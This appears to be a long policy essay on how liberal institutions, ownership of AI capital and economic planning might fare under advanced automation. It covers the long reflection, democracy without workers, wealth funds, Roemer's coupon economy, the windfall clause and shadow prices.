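The long reflection is an older idea, which MacAskill developed with Ord. In Ord's plan for humanity, quoted in *What is existential security?*, it comes after people have made themselves safe from extinction and before they set out to achieve their potential. In early descriptions collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value before they settled other stars or committed civilisation to one path. Compared with a future of billions of years, he said, this is like a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing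 a career. Other proposals range from centuries to a million years, according to *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021).

Goldstein and Salib object that liberal societies grow, and that growth transforms them. Even at 3% a year, the economy would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years. To spend those 200 years preparing for such a change, people would first have to stop it, which might mean banning AI development and space settlement. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that stopping growth could make people worse at moral thinking. When people can gain only at others' expense, they put their effort into politics, and their moral arguments become propaganda for their own side. The article concedes that a ban on growth is only one reading of the proposal.

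One reply is that superintelligence might make the reflection fairly short in calendar time, as MacAskill now says. But then AI would do most of the reflecting, and Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if it reached conclusions that people rejected. In 2018, MacAskill said that AI should supply the arguments and people should make the judgements, perhaps handing more of the judgements to AI very gradually. That would keep people in control but limit the reflection to the speed of human thought.

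Another reply is that slowing down isn't illiberal if voters choose it. Elected governments have already used the Outer Space Treaty to restrict what countries can claim in space. MacAskill proposes further limits, which might apply only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. He would also have major new laws and institutions expire after, say, 20 years unless renewed. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, set a precedent by starting under interim agreements. This largely answers the charge of illiberalism, but the reflection is unlikely to last 10,000 years if voters can end it every 20 years.

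### Whether democracy needs workers

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich share power because the poor might revolt. Workers could also strike, and governments needed them to fight in large wars. If AI took over most work and much of the policing, ordinary people would lose much of this bargaining power, as Kulveit and colleagues warn.

Goldstein and Salib reply that cheap and powerful weapons could give rulers more reason to fear their citizens, and that AI agents with their own goals might demand a share of the wealth. Relying on either to sustain democracy would be dangerous, and the AI agents would have no obvious reason to demand anything for humans.

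Defenders of markets and democracy have a better reply about taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government living off AI profits to one living off oil, but the theory they draw on is about income that comes from abroad and takes only a few people to collect. A government that taxed AI companies at home would depend on the citizens who owned them. If few people owned such a company, the majority could vote to tax it or even seize it. This assumes that elections still work and that the government can enforce its decisions against the company, which might be difficult if the company also ran the software for the police and the army.

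The treatment of retired people is some evidence for Goldstein and Salib's view. Retired people do little paid work and would be unlikely to win a revolution, yet governments in rich countries pay them large pensions, partly because they vote. So people don't need bargaining power as workers to benefit from a functioning democracy. They may still need some kind of power to keep it functioning, such as the ability of soldiers and officials to refuse to help a president who cancels an election. Goldstein and Salib accepted on the podcast that AGI could make autocracy more competitive, because loyal AI bureaucrats and soldiers could remove the need for human supporters. This is a large concession because their arguments about public goods and commitment both assume that leaders need those supporters.

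It also matters which kind of power people have. A reader's comment on *The Technology of Liberalism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a slave in a diamond mine can be very productive and still have no political power. The commenter thinks democracy spread because guns made peasants dangerous to knights, so democracy depends on how widely military power is shared. If that is right, giving everyone shares in AI companies would not protect democracy by itself. MacAskill's proposals address the problem more directly. He wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers, more than one branch of government to oversee it, and the AI itself to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. These proposals fit within liberalism, but nobody has tested them against a determined government.

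### The comparison with Marx

Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industry, such as pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, and concluded that capitalism would end in crisis. They answer that wages are now far higher than in his time, inequality is lower and political power is more widely spread. They think Marx's prediction failed because he couldn't foresee how markets and governments would adapt.

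Defenders of markets are right that industrialization raised wages in the long run, but in Britain most of the gains from the first sixty years did not go to workers. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

The record on inequality is more mixed. Thomas Piketty estimates that the richest tenth of Europeans owned around 90% of private wealth before the First World War and around 60% a century later. He attributes much of the fall to the two world wars and the policies that followed them. In the United States, the share of income going to the richest has risen since about 1980.

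Democracy also deserves less credit for the early improvements than Goldstein and Salib give it. When Marx published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867, most British men and all British women could not vote in parliamentary elections. Germany introduced national health insurance in 1883 under a chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, who answered to the emperor and wanted to draw workers away from socialism. Fear of Marx's followers may have led governments to make reforms that helped prove him wrong.

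Acemoglu is now less confident that liberal institutions will keep adapting. In *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?* he argues that democracy's earlier success depended on a commitment to shared prosperity, which an educated elite then abandoned. Matt Lucky, who reviewed the book, notes that rights and liberties have declined around the world for two decades.

AI may also differ from earlier machines because it might do the new jobs as well as the old ones. Goldstein and Salib observe that nobody in the nineteenth century could have imagined a coal miner's descendants working as ultrasound technicians. Those new jobs existed because machines couldn't do them. People could still earn high wages alongside advanced AI if AI systems always had something more valuable to do, just as a surgeon who types quickly still hires a typist. But Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this would not hold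 if AI competed with people for scarce things they need to live, such as land and energy.

The history of industry gives good reason to distrust forecasts that extend one bad trend and assume nobody will respond, but much less reason to expect a response in time to help the first people who need it.

### Correcting mistakes in time

Error correction may be the best of the five arguments for democracy, because voters don't have to know which policy is right to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. Goldstein and Salib think error correction will become more valuable as the future becomes harder to predict and long-lived dictators can entrench their mistakes for longer.

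Elections are slow compared with the pace of change in some AI forecasts. MacAskill considers an economy that doubles every six months, which he calls highly destabilising. Such an economy would grow 256-fold in a four-year term, as much as one growing at 3% a year would in almost 190 years. Governments can act between elections, and the American export order of June 2026 cut off two AI models within hours, but officials made that decision and voters had no say in it beforehand. Governing at that speed means relying more on executive power, the part of government democracies usually try hardest to restrain.

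AI might speed up democratic government too. In the interview *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, Shulman describes an AI adviser that tells a government which regulations and officials are delaying a vaccine. Such advice would help a government find its mistakes sooner, but parliaments would still have to agree on what to do about them, and the people responsible might not want to listen.

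Some mistakes can't be corrected, because voters can't remove a government after human extinction or a coup backed by an army of machines. Dictatorships are no better at avoiding such mistakes and are probably worse, so this is no reason to prefer them. But to prevent a disaster that has no precedent, an elected government has to impose burdens now for a benefit that voters may never see. A rival system could improve on liberalism here if it acted on good forecasts before the harm became visible and still let citizens remove the people who acted on bad ones.

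## Sharing ownership of AI and other capital

Most adults today live on their own or a relative's wages, so they have an income no matter who owns the factories. If AI did most of the work, most income would go to the owners of the machines, and everyone else would depend on what the owners or the government paid them. One response is to tax the owners every year and hand out the money, and another is to give everyone a share in owning the machines.

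### When machines can replace workers

The labour share is the part of national income that people earn by working. How it changes as machines accumulate depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily firms can use machines in place of workers. If σ is below 1, machines need workers, so each extra machine earns its owner less and makes workers more valuable. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* gives the example of a third hammer, which adds little when people have only two hands. If σ is above 1, machines stay profitable even when there are too few people to run them.

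In a standard growth model with unchanging technology, the formula is:

labour share = 1 / (1 + c × k^((σ − 1)/σ))

Here k is the factor by which capital per worker has grown, and c is the initial ratio of capital income to labour income. Labour receives about 60% of US income, so c is about 40/60, or 0.67.

| σ | Labour share if capital per worker grows 10-fold | If it grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
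| 0.5 | 94% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 32% | 4.5% |

Most estimates put σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, well below 1, as Albrecht explains in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that supports this for the United States. Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations until a war or some other shock interrupts the process. Because of this low σ, Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, but they expect him to be right about a future in which AI pushes σ above 1. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, the labour share falls towards zero in every standard model of automation if automation goes far enough.

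Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 2 and capital grows tenfold, output per worker grows to about 3.5 times its original level and wages rise by 86%, even though labour's share nearly halves. Wages fall if a robot can do the whole job for less than a person earns now, because no employer will pay a person much more than the robot costs. People might keep paying for musicians or nurses because they are human, but this would hold up the labour share only if such work made up a large part of total spending.

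Ownership of capital is far more unequal than income. The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies, which 42% of Americans don't own at all. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes, which don't help build robots. Trammell and Patel suggest that after full automation the Gini coefficient for income might be about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

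### Whether the gaps would be permanent

Trammell and Patel think wealth gaps would widen proportionally even if everybody used equally good AI investment advisers, because the rich save more and can buy into fast-growing companies before the public can. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Small differences in returns compound, so a fortune growing at 6% a year would be about 2.6 times as large after a century as one that started equal and grew at 5%. In the past, new entrepreneurs and rising wages counteracted this widening, but neither would do so if machines replaced both entrepreneurs and workers.

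*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay from about January 2025, collects reasons for doubt. Large families could split up fortunes, for instance, though some of the rich would have few children. Ordinary people could also save. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, somebody who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million. But the money of people who were already rich would grow a thousandfold too, so saving would not narrow the gap with them, and it would open a new gap between early savers and people born later.

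The essay's most convincing reason is political. Voters who tolerate large fortunes because capitalism produces growth might be less willing to accept billionaires who never die and do not work. Trammell and Patel agree that a steep enough tax on capital would stop inequality from spiralling, and that full automation would remove one of the usual objections, since governments would no longer need to let people keep their earnings to make them work. But the tax would hurt growth more than it does now, because growth in an automated economy comes from saving and building more machines. The inequality would be permanent only if governments could not or would not tax capital heavily enough, which depends on who controls them.

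Trammell and Patel also give a reason to share the assets as well as the income: it would spread some of the power that the state would otherwise hold. The main designs differ a good deal in how much power they would spread.

| Design | Who holds the assets | Who votes | Who is paid | Change in who steers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon economy | All adults, through shares they can't cash in | Shareholders, for some directors | All adults | Moderate |
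| *The Blueprint* | The public, through banks and state agencies | The workers in each firm | Workers and the treasury | Large |
| Worker cooperative | Usually its members | Its members | Its members | Inside the firm only |
| Public wealth fund | The state | The fund's managers | Citizens or the treasury | Small, unless its stakes are large |
| Windfall clause | Existing shareholders | Existing shareholders | Whoever the company has promised to pay | None |
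| Publicly owned AI | A public body | Officials or elected boards | Users and the treasury | Large |

### Roemer's coupon economy

The economist John Roemer's proposal, discussed in *Equal Shares* (1996), keeps the stock market but lets people buy company shares only with coupons. Each citizen receives an equal portion of the country's coupons on reaching adulthood. The shares pay dividends in ordinary money and carry votes for at least some of the directors. Nobody may give shares away or exchange coupons for dollars, and shares and coupons both return to the state when their holder dies.

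The ban on selling shares for cash keeps ownership spread out. When Russia privatised its industry in the early 1990s, the government gave citizens vouchers that they could sell. Many who needed money sold them cheaply, and a small number of people ended up owning much of the economy. Under Roemer's rules, a poor citizen could exchange shares in one company for shares in another but couldn't sell them to a rich citizen for money. According to the seminar notes *Interrogations #6. Social empowerment and the economy*, most people would probably put their coupons into mutual funds, so their dividends would stay nearly equal.

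A company can't pay for a factory with coupons, so it would raise most of its money from state-run banks. *Book Review* (2014), an essay on Roemer's *A Future for Socialism*, compares this with the Japanese keiretsu, groups of companies, each with a bank that lends to its members. Coupon prices would show the banks which companies investors expected to do well. The state could charge some industries less interest than others, for example to favour vaccines over addictive apps.

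Roemer also argues that equal ownership would change what shareholders want. Suppose an AI product earns $34 billion and does $500 worth of harm to each of 340 million Americans. Someone who owns 10% of the company gains $3.4 billion and loses $500, so they have a strong reason to lobby for it. If all Americans owned equal shares, each would gain $100 and lose $500, so they would vote to stop it. This is the best argument that wider ownership would improve steering, but it applies only when the people harmed are also the owners. Shareholders would still vote for a product that mostly harmed foreigners or future generations.

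Roemer's critics disagree about what is wrong with the model. Wonnell (1998), in *Roemer and Market Socialism*, argues that it would create bad incentives for almost everyone, from shareholders to public officials, and doubts that it would protect the environment. One problem is that people who can never sell their shares for cash may push for high dividends now at the expense of growth, especially if they are old and the shares will go to the state when they die. From the left, Hahnel, in *A Future for Socialism*, a review with the same title as Roemer's book, objects that the model would change very little, and that if it were all that remained of socialism, "socialism should be dead". Roemer defends his caution by analogy with biology, where an organism is more likely to survive one mutation than two at once.

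The system would also need accounts that nobody could fake or trade illegally. The Bactra Review of *A Future for Socialism* finds Roemer too confident about the software. AI has made such accounts harder to secure because it can cheaply imitate a face or forge a document. In *Capitalism may be reinventing socialism*, Gomes (2026) expects the cost of proving ownership to rise for every kind of property. When central banks tested payment signatures that could withstand quantum computers, checking a signature took about seven times as long as before.

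### Worker-run firms

Roemer leaves managers in charge of workers, whereas *The Blueprint* (Beggs, Burgis and Sunkara, 2026) proposes that workers elect the people who run their firms. As in Schweickart's market socialism, firms sell at market prices and in effect rent their equipment from the public, here through public banks. Workers receive a wage and a share of what is left after costs. A firm can go bankrupt, but nobody can buy or sell it. A labour board sets minimum pay for each type of job, to stop firms from competing by underpaying their members. A large state sector provides services such as health care and education outside the market.

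*Being against capitalism isn't enough*, an extract from the book, argues that votes at work matter so much because a worker's main individual power under capitalism is to quit, and most companies can replace a worker more easily than the worker can replace the income.

Economists have long suspected that worker-run firms would invest too little. ZNetwork's *We Can Craft a Workable Workplace Democracy for a Socialist Future*, whose model is very close to the one in *The Blueprint*, discusses this concern, known as the horizon problem. Suppose a machine costs $10,000 per member and earns $1,500 per member each year for ten years. It is a good investment, but a member who will retire in three years would pay $10,000 and get back only $4,500, so he would vote against it. If a public bank bought the machine and charged the firm $1,200 per member each year to use it, he would gain $300 a year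 from the start and vote for it.

Bank ownership also deals with another problem. Sunkara (2026) says in *Market Socialism Against Capitalism* that if workers kept all the profits from the equipment they used, everyone would want to work on an oil rig and nobody in a childcare centre. Oil workers lose much of this advantage if the banks charge them rent for the equipment. But the banks then decide which firms can grow, and a government that wants to win an election may pressure them to keep a failing factory open. Sunkara blames this practice, known as the soft budget constraint, for much of the waste in the Soviet economy. He insists that inefficient firms must be allowed to fail, but this rule is easiest to break when a firm is about to close.

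Real cooperatives are the best evidence about firms like these. Liberal Currents' *Democratic Socialism Gets Serious*, a review of the book, quotes its claim that they do at least as well as conventional firms in productivity and survival, and several studies support it:

- **France.** Fathi Fakhfakh, Virginie Pérotin and Mónica Gago (2012) compared the output of worker-run and conventional firms with similar amounts of labour and capital. The worker-run firms were at least as productive, and in several industries the conventional firms would have produced more by organising work as cooperatives did.
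- **Uruguay.** Gabriel Burdín (2014) used social security records from 1997 to 2009 that covered every worker-managed firm in the country. In any given period, these firms were 24% to 38% less likely to close than conventional ones, after adjusting for other differences.
- **Italy.** John Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi (2006) found that cooperatives paid about 14% less on average than conventional firms and changed wages more often, but kept employment steadier.

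None of these researchers randomly assigned firms to be cooperatives. Workers presumably set up cooperatives where they expect them to succeed, often in businesses that need little capital. So the studies show that worker-controlled firms can be efficient in some industries, but not how well they would do in chip-making or frontier AI.

Automation makes the model less useful. An AI company might have 5,000 members and $500 billion worth of chips and data centres, or $100 million of public capital per member. Giving those members a vote would do little for the hundreds of millions of people who didn't work there. As machines replaced workers, each firm would have fewer voters, but its decisions would affect just as many people. The public could still influence the company through the banks, or move it into the state sector, where Sunkara would already put energy and telecommunications. Either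 would make it a form of publicly owned AI, which has its own difficulties.

### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund invests on behalf of a whole population. Norway's government built its fund from oil and gas revenue, and the fund is now worth roughly $2 trillion and holds shares in thousands of foreign companies. The government spends about 3% of it a year through the ordinary budget rather than sending money to individual citizens. Alaska's Permanent Fund is also based on oil, but it has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000.

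Sharing in AI companies would bring in less per person than many people expect. Suppose a US fund owned 10% of a company worth $1.75 trillion, which was Anthropic's value on its first day of trading:

1. The stake is worth $175 billion.
2. Paying out 4% a year gives $7 billion.
3. Divided among 340 million people, that is about $21 each.

Paying everyone even a modest income of $12,000 a year would cost $4.08 trillion a year and require a fund of about $102 trillion. The fund would have to own 58 companies of Anthropic's size outright. Such a fund is realistic only if AI makes the economy far bigger, which is also when people would need it most.

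Whether the fund redistributes wealth depends on how it gets its shares. If the government bought the 10% at the market price, taxpayers would each pay about $515 up front in return for $21 a year and any rise in the share price. That would give people who own no shares a stake in AI, but it would take nothing from the present owners, who would receive full value. To redistribute wealth, a fund has to get its shares for less than they are worth, or buy them with taxes that fall mainly on the rich.

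Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the first of these in June 2026. *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that his bill would levy a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares into a fund worth nearly $7 trillion. An initial payout of 5% would give everyone about $1,000 a year, and an independent commission could block company decisions that harmed the public (McNeal, 2026, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*). The commission's power makes this a plan for steering AI companies as well as sharing their profits. Some of the money could also go to housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

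OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* suggested a milder fund in April 2026. The fund would be managed nationally, start partly with money from AI companies, and invest in AI firms and other businesses (*OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four day work week*). Every citizen would get a stake, including those with no investments (Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). The document also recommends higher taxes on capital gains for top earners and on corporate income from AI (summarized by The Decoder). It describes these ideas as early and exploratory, and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to develop them. A fund with small stakes in many companies would pay citizens without giving them much say in any of those companies.

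One objection is that taking half of a company's shares could discourage investment, because investors would expect it to happen again. The company itself could go on operating as before, since taking shares removes no money from its bank account. But if someone invests $100 hoping to get $150 back, and sees a 20% chance that the government will take half of that, the expected payment falls to $135 and the expected profit from $50 to $35. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) also objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind the funds in Norway and Alaska. Oil does make an easier starting point, because it can't move abroad and usually belongs to the state before anyone drills for it.

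The political objections are more serious for steering. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that a government that owns AI companies has a reason never to let them fail. It would also have a reason not to slow them down. Under the Sanders fund, a safety rule that cut AI companies' value by 10% would cost every voter about $100 a year, and the companies would surely tell voters so. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may welcome public stakes as insurance against regulation.

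Norway has already had this kind of trouble. In November 2025, its parliament suspended the rules that required its fund to sell shares in companies on ethical grounds, after the finance minister warned that the rules might force the fund out of the biggest technology companies. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes overlook the civic benefits. A fund could give citizens more reason to follow AI companies, but it is hard to predict whether they would focus more on safety or on the dividend.

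Owners can also defeat such plans. In the 1970s the Swedish economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large firms issue new shares worth 20% of their profits each year to funds controlled by workers. In a firm whose profits were 10% of its value, the funds would have owned half after about 35 years. Sunkara recalls that businesses treated the plan as a threat to their existence. The Social Democrats passed only a much weaker version, which a later government abolished. Alaska's dividend is popular with voters, but in 2016 the governor cut it from about $2,000 to about $1,000 when oil revenue fell.

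### How people respond to regular payments

A common worry about dividends is that people will stop working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, tested this in Alaska. They compared Alaska's job market after the dividend began in 1982 with an average of other US states, weighted to match Alaska's job market before then. The dividend had no effect on overall employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people worked less, while others found jobs because Alaskans spent more in local shops and restaurants. Only one state received the dividend, so it is hard to rule out that something else in Alaska's economy hid an effect.

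The OpenResearch trial paid much more and chose its recipients at random. OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 similar people $50 a month for comparison. Eva Vivalt and colleagues published the first results on employment in 2024. Compared with the group that got $50, those who got $1,000 were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force and worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours less a week. Their yearly income apart from the payments was about $1,500 lower, or roughly 12 cents for each dollar they received. They mostly spent the extra time on leisure and did not find better jobs.

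The two results are compatible. Alaska's payments were small but went to everyone in the state, so local businesses gained customers, while the trial's larger payments went to too few people to affect local businesses. A national dividend of $12,000 would be as large as the trial's payments and as widespread as Alaska's, a combination nobody has tested for long. People working less is a problem only while the economy needs their labor, so the evidence is most relevant to the years when AI has taken over some jobs but not most of them. It can't show how people would live if they had no prospect of a job.

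### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding commitment to donate part of any future profits that are very large relative to world output. In one illustration, a company donates nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

If world output is $120 trillion, a company that earned $100 billion would owe nothing. One that earned $3 trillion would owe 1% of $1.08 trillion plus 20% of $1.8 trillion, or about $371 billion. That is about $45 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. The sum is small, but unlike an American fund, the clause could pay people in countries that have no AI companies. Trammell and Patel expect such countries to fall behind after full automation, because poor countries have caught up in the past by putting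 underused workers to better use.

Promising to share windfall profits costs a company almost nothing at first, so it might agree. But if the profits ever arrive, its owners will want to escape the promise. They could move profits to another firm or reinvest everything so that little profit appeared. OpenAI once had a similar rule, which limited its first investors to 100 times what they had put in and gave the rest to its non-profit parent. In 2025, long before any investor was likely to reach the limit, the company replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about a quarter of them. The non-profit kept the right to appoint the company's board, but the public lost its claim on nearly all of any enormous profit. A windfall clause would need an outside party with the legal power and the motive to enforce it. Even then, it would change only who received the profits,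 because the company would still choose what to build.

### Publicly owned AI

A government that wants to decide what AI companies build could own one. Switzerland took a step in this direction in September 2025, when two of its public universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose code, training methods and weights anyone can inspect. Apertus is much smaller than the leading companies' models, and competing with those would require budgets that few parliaments would approve. But a less capable public model can still be useful to schools or to researchers who want to study how such systems work.

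Chapman (2026), in *AI Socialism*, gives other examples, such as a nurses' union that helps run software for medical notes so that it saves time and patients' records aren't sold. He asks who could challenge, inspect or leave a single public owner of the main AI systems. A state monopoly could refuse service to its critics or record everything they asked. Chapman would have workers elect councils that can see budgets and safety reports, with seats reserved for the people the systems affect. A national fund could own computing equipment but would not have a monopoly. Some post-growth writers would instead treat AI as a commons, with its users setting the rules.

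Public ownership affects how AI is steered more directly than a dividend does, but not always for the better. A public developer has no shareholders pushing it to hurry, but rivalry with other countries or an approaching election could still do so. Chapman's councils would face the same pressure if their members' jobs depended on the next model. Having several public developers and letting outsiders test their systems would reduce the danger of one body controlling everything, but it would also bring back some of the competition that public ownership was supposed to remove.

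### Capital flight

Owners who expect to lose part of their wealth can invest elsewhere without moving existing factories, by building the next ones in another country. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its taxes, so the investor puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital after about eight years. At 100% a year, which might be possible in a fully automated economy, it would take about seven months. Trammell and Patel add that robot factories wouldn't need to be near skilled workers, so they could be built almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space.

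Countries can pressure tax havens today because havens are small, but a haven that attracted most of the world's robots might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel therefore think a tax on capital would need worldwide agreement, which would become harder to reach as the rewards for breaking it grew. Taxing land and other natural resources avoids this problem because nobody can move them, but they account for only about 5% of the world's income.

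Roemer's design limits capital flight better than an ordinary tax does. According to the seminar notes *Sociology 929 Interrogations week 4. Market Socialism*, Wright argued that its ownership structure would remove the problem. Citizens can't convert their coupons into dollars and take them abroad, and Roemer would restrict international capital flows to stop them from doing so indirectly. But these restrictions can't stop would-be founders from leaving, and they might prefer a country where they could keep the shares in their companies.

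Norway buys shares all over the world, so its citizens gain from automation wherever it happens. A small country with no AI industry could do the same if it had the money. Its citizens would then have an income from AI, but foreign companies and governments would decide what the AI did.

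## Allocating resources by plan instead of by price

A country can change who owns its machines and still let prices determine what the machines make. Roemer's coupon economy and most of the worker-run firms in *The Blueprint* work this way. Economic planning changes the answer to the second of the five questions by using an explicit plan to determine whether steel goes into ambulances or yachts. Planners could in principle put safety or future generations ahead of profit, which is why planning appeals to some people who worry about technology. Economists have argued for a century about whether planning can work, and AI has reopened the argument because many of the old objections were about the limits of human planners.

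### The socialist calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He accepted that people in a socialist state would still trade consumer goods. If smokers swapped one cigar for five cigarettes, officials could take that rate into account when deciding how much of each to make. But the state would own every coal mine and blast furnace, so nobody would trade them and they would have no prices.

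Planning officials would easily see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, but they would find it much harder to choose how to produce things, such as whether to generate electricity from a river or extend a coal mine. The two projects use different amounts of labour, steel and land over many years. A private firm can add up these costs in money, but the officials would only have quantities with no common unit. Mises rejected hours of labour as a substitute for money because labour varies in quality and two products can take the same labour but different amounts of scarce material.

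Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, replied in 1936 that the state could find the missing prices by trial and error:

1. A central planning board announces a price for every producer good, starting from any guess.
2. The managers of state firms choose the cheapest way to produce at those prices, and expand until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for.
3. The board raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything that piles up.
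4. The board repeats this until supply matches demand.

Under Lange's proposal, consumers would still choose what to buy at market prices. Lange credited Mises with making socialists face the problem of planning. Near the end of his life, he wrote in *The Computer and the Market* that he would now answer his critics by saying that computers could solve the equations directly. He admitted that his original proposal had assumed that prices would settle. In 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf constructed a model economy in which this kind of price adjustment cycles forever without settling.

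Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody has all the figures needed to solve a planner's equations. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Such facts change daily, and official statistics lose them by lumping together things that differ in place and quality. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and its users economise, though few of them know why it rose. Hayek granted that a single mind with all the facts could also solve the problem, but only by giving each resource a number that worked like a price.

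Hayek went further in a 1968 lecture, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He argued that competition uncovers facts that would otherwise remain unknown, and compared it to a race, which nobody would hold if they already knew the winner. A planner can't know which new products will sell until somebody has tried to sell them. Hayek also conceded that nobody can measure how well competition uncovers such facts, because nobody knows which ones it missed. He relied instead on the overall record of societies that use competition. That record supports his view, but those societies also differed from planned ones in their politics and starting wealth.

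The debate mixes up four problems that a planned economy would have to solve:

- **Computing:** working out the best plan from the available figures.
- **Eliciting knowledge:** getting the figures from the people who know them, including things they can't easily put into words.
- **Incentives:** giving people reasons to report honestly and carry out the plan well.
- **Innovation:** finding products and methods that nobody has thought of yet.

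Some critics of markets accept that the last three questions are still open. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, say that mathematical programming and modern computers have settled the question of computation in favour of central planning. They add that the old debate assumed that the planning board knew what every firm could do and that everyone followed its instructions.

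### Linear programming and shadow prices

Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician, developed a way of computing the best plan in 1939. His method, linear programming, finds the highest value of some total when resources are limited. Suppose a factory makes x tractors and y pumps a day. A tractor is worth $3,000 and a pump $5,000. The factory can assemble at most 4 tractors. Each pump takes 2 hours on a pump line that runs for 12 hours a day. A tractor takes 3 tonnes of steel and a pump 2, and there are 18 tonnes. In thousands of dollars, the problem is:

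maximise 3x + 5y

subject to x ≤ 4, 2y ≤ 12 and 3x + 2y ≤ 18

The best plan is to make 6 pumps, the most the line allows, and use the remaining 6 tonnes of steel for 2 tractors, which gives a total output worth 36. The calculation also produces a shadow price for each resource, which is how much one more unit of it would add to that total.

| Resource | Available | Used | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
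| Tractor assembly places | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pump-line hours | 12 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Tonnes of steel | 18 | 18 | 1 |

Another tonne of steel would make a third of a tractor, worth 1. Another hour on the pump line would make half a pump, worth 2.5, but would take a tonne of steel away from tractors, so the net gain is 1.5. Managers can use these numbers as they would use market prices. If an engineer proposes a plough worth 3 that needs one pump-line hour and 2 tonnes of steel, the manager can reject it without redoing the plan, because those inputs are worth 3.5. Planners can therefore value producer goods that nobody trades, which Mises had thought impossible.

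*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) applies Kantorovich's result to an economy in which machines do all the work. A plan cannot be improved by a small change if and only if there are shadow prices at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. Central optimisation and competing profit-seekers can therefore reach the same outcome. But McAllester's planner still gets the value of consumer goods from what people buy, and has to keep measuring it as production changes. The theorem describes the best plan but gives little help with finding it or collecting the figures.

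In the factory, suppose the tractor department wants more steel and falsely reports that a tractor is worth 9. The planner then chooses 4 tractors and 3 pumps and expects a value of 51. The true value is 27, a quarter less than before. The arithmetic is correct, so a faster computer would only reach the same bad plan sooner. The shadow prices are also wrong. Steel appears to be worth 2.5 a tonne, and another tractor assembly place appears to be worth 1.5 when it is worth nothing. The planner might then build tractor capacity that nobody needs.

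A small lie would do no harm here, because the plan stays the same as long as the reported value is below 7.5, but the department has no reason to stay below that. Economists have designed payment rules, called Groves mechanisms, under which a department does best by reporting honestly. Suppose the department cares about the true value of its tractors, and the planner also pays it the value of the pumps that the factory makes. The department then gets 6 + 30 = 36 if it is honest and 12 + 15 = 27 if it lies. These rules can fail when departments collude, and they require the department to know the true value.

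In much of the United States, electricity grid operators collect offers from power stations, compute the cheapest way to meet demand every few minutes, and pay prices that are essentially shadow prices. The computation works very well, but in 2013 the bank JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million to settle accusations that it had used misleading offers to extract excessive payments from grid operators in California and the Midwest.

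### Designs for a planned economy

Designs for planned economies differ in who decides what to produce, which is not always a single office, and in what they use to judge scarcity or cost.

| Design | Who decides output | What guides them | Hardest problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet material balances | Central planners and ministries | Physical quotas | Incentives |
| Cybersyn | Managers, with help from above | Daily production figures | Choosing goals |
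| Labour-time planning | A public planning office | Hours of labour | Scarce materials and innovation |
| Participatory economics | Councils of workers and consumers | Provisional prices | People's time |
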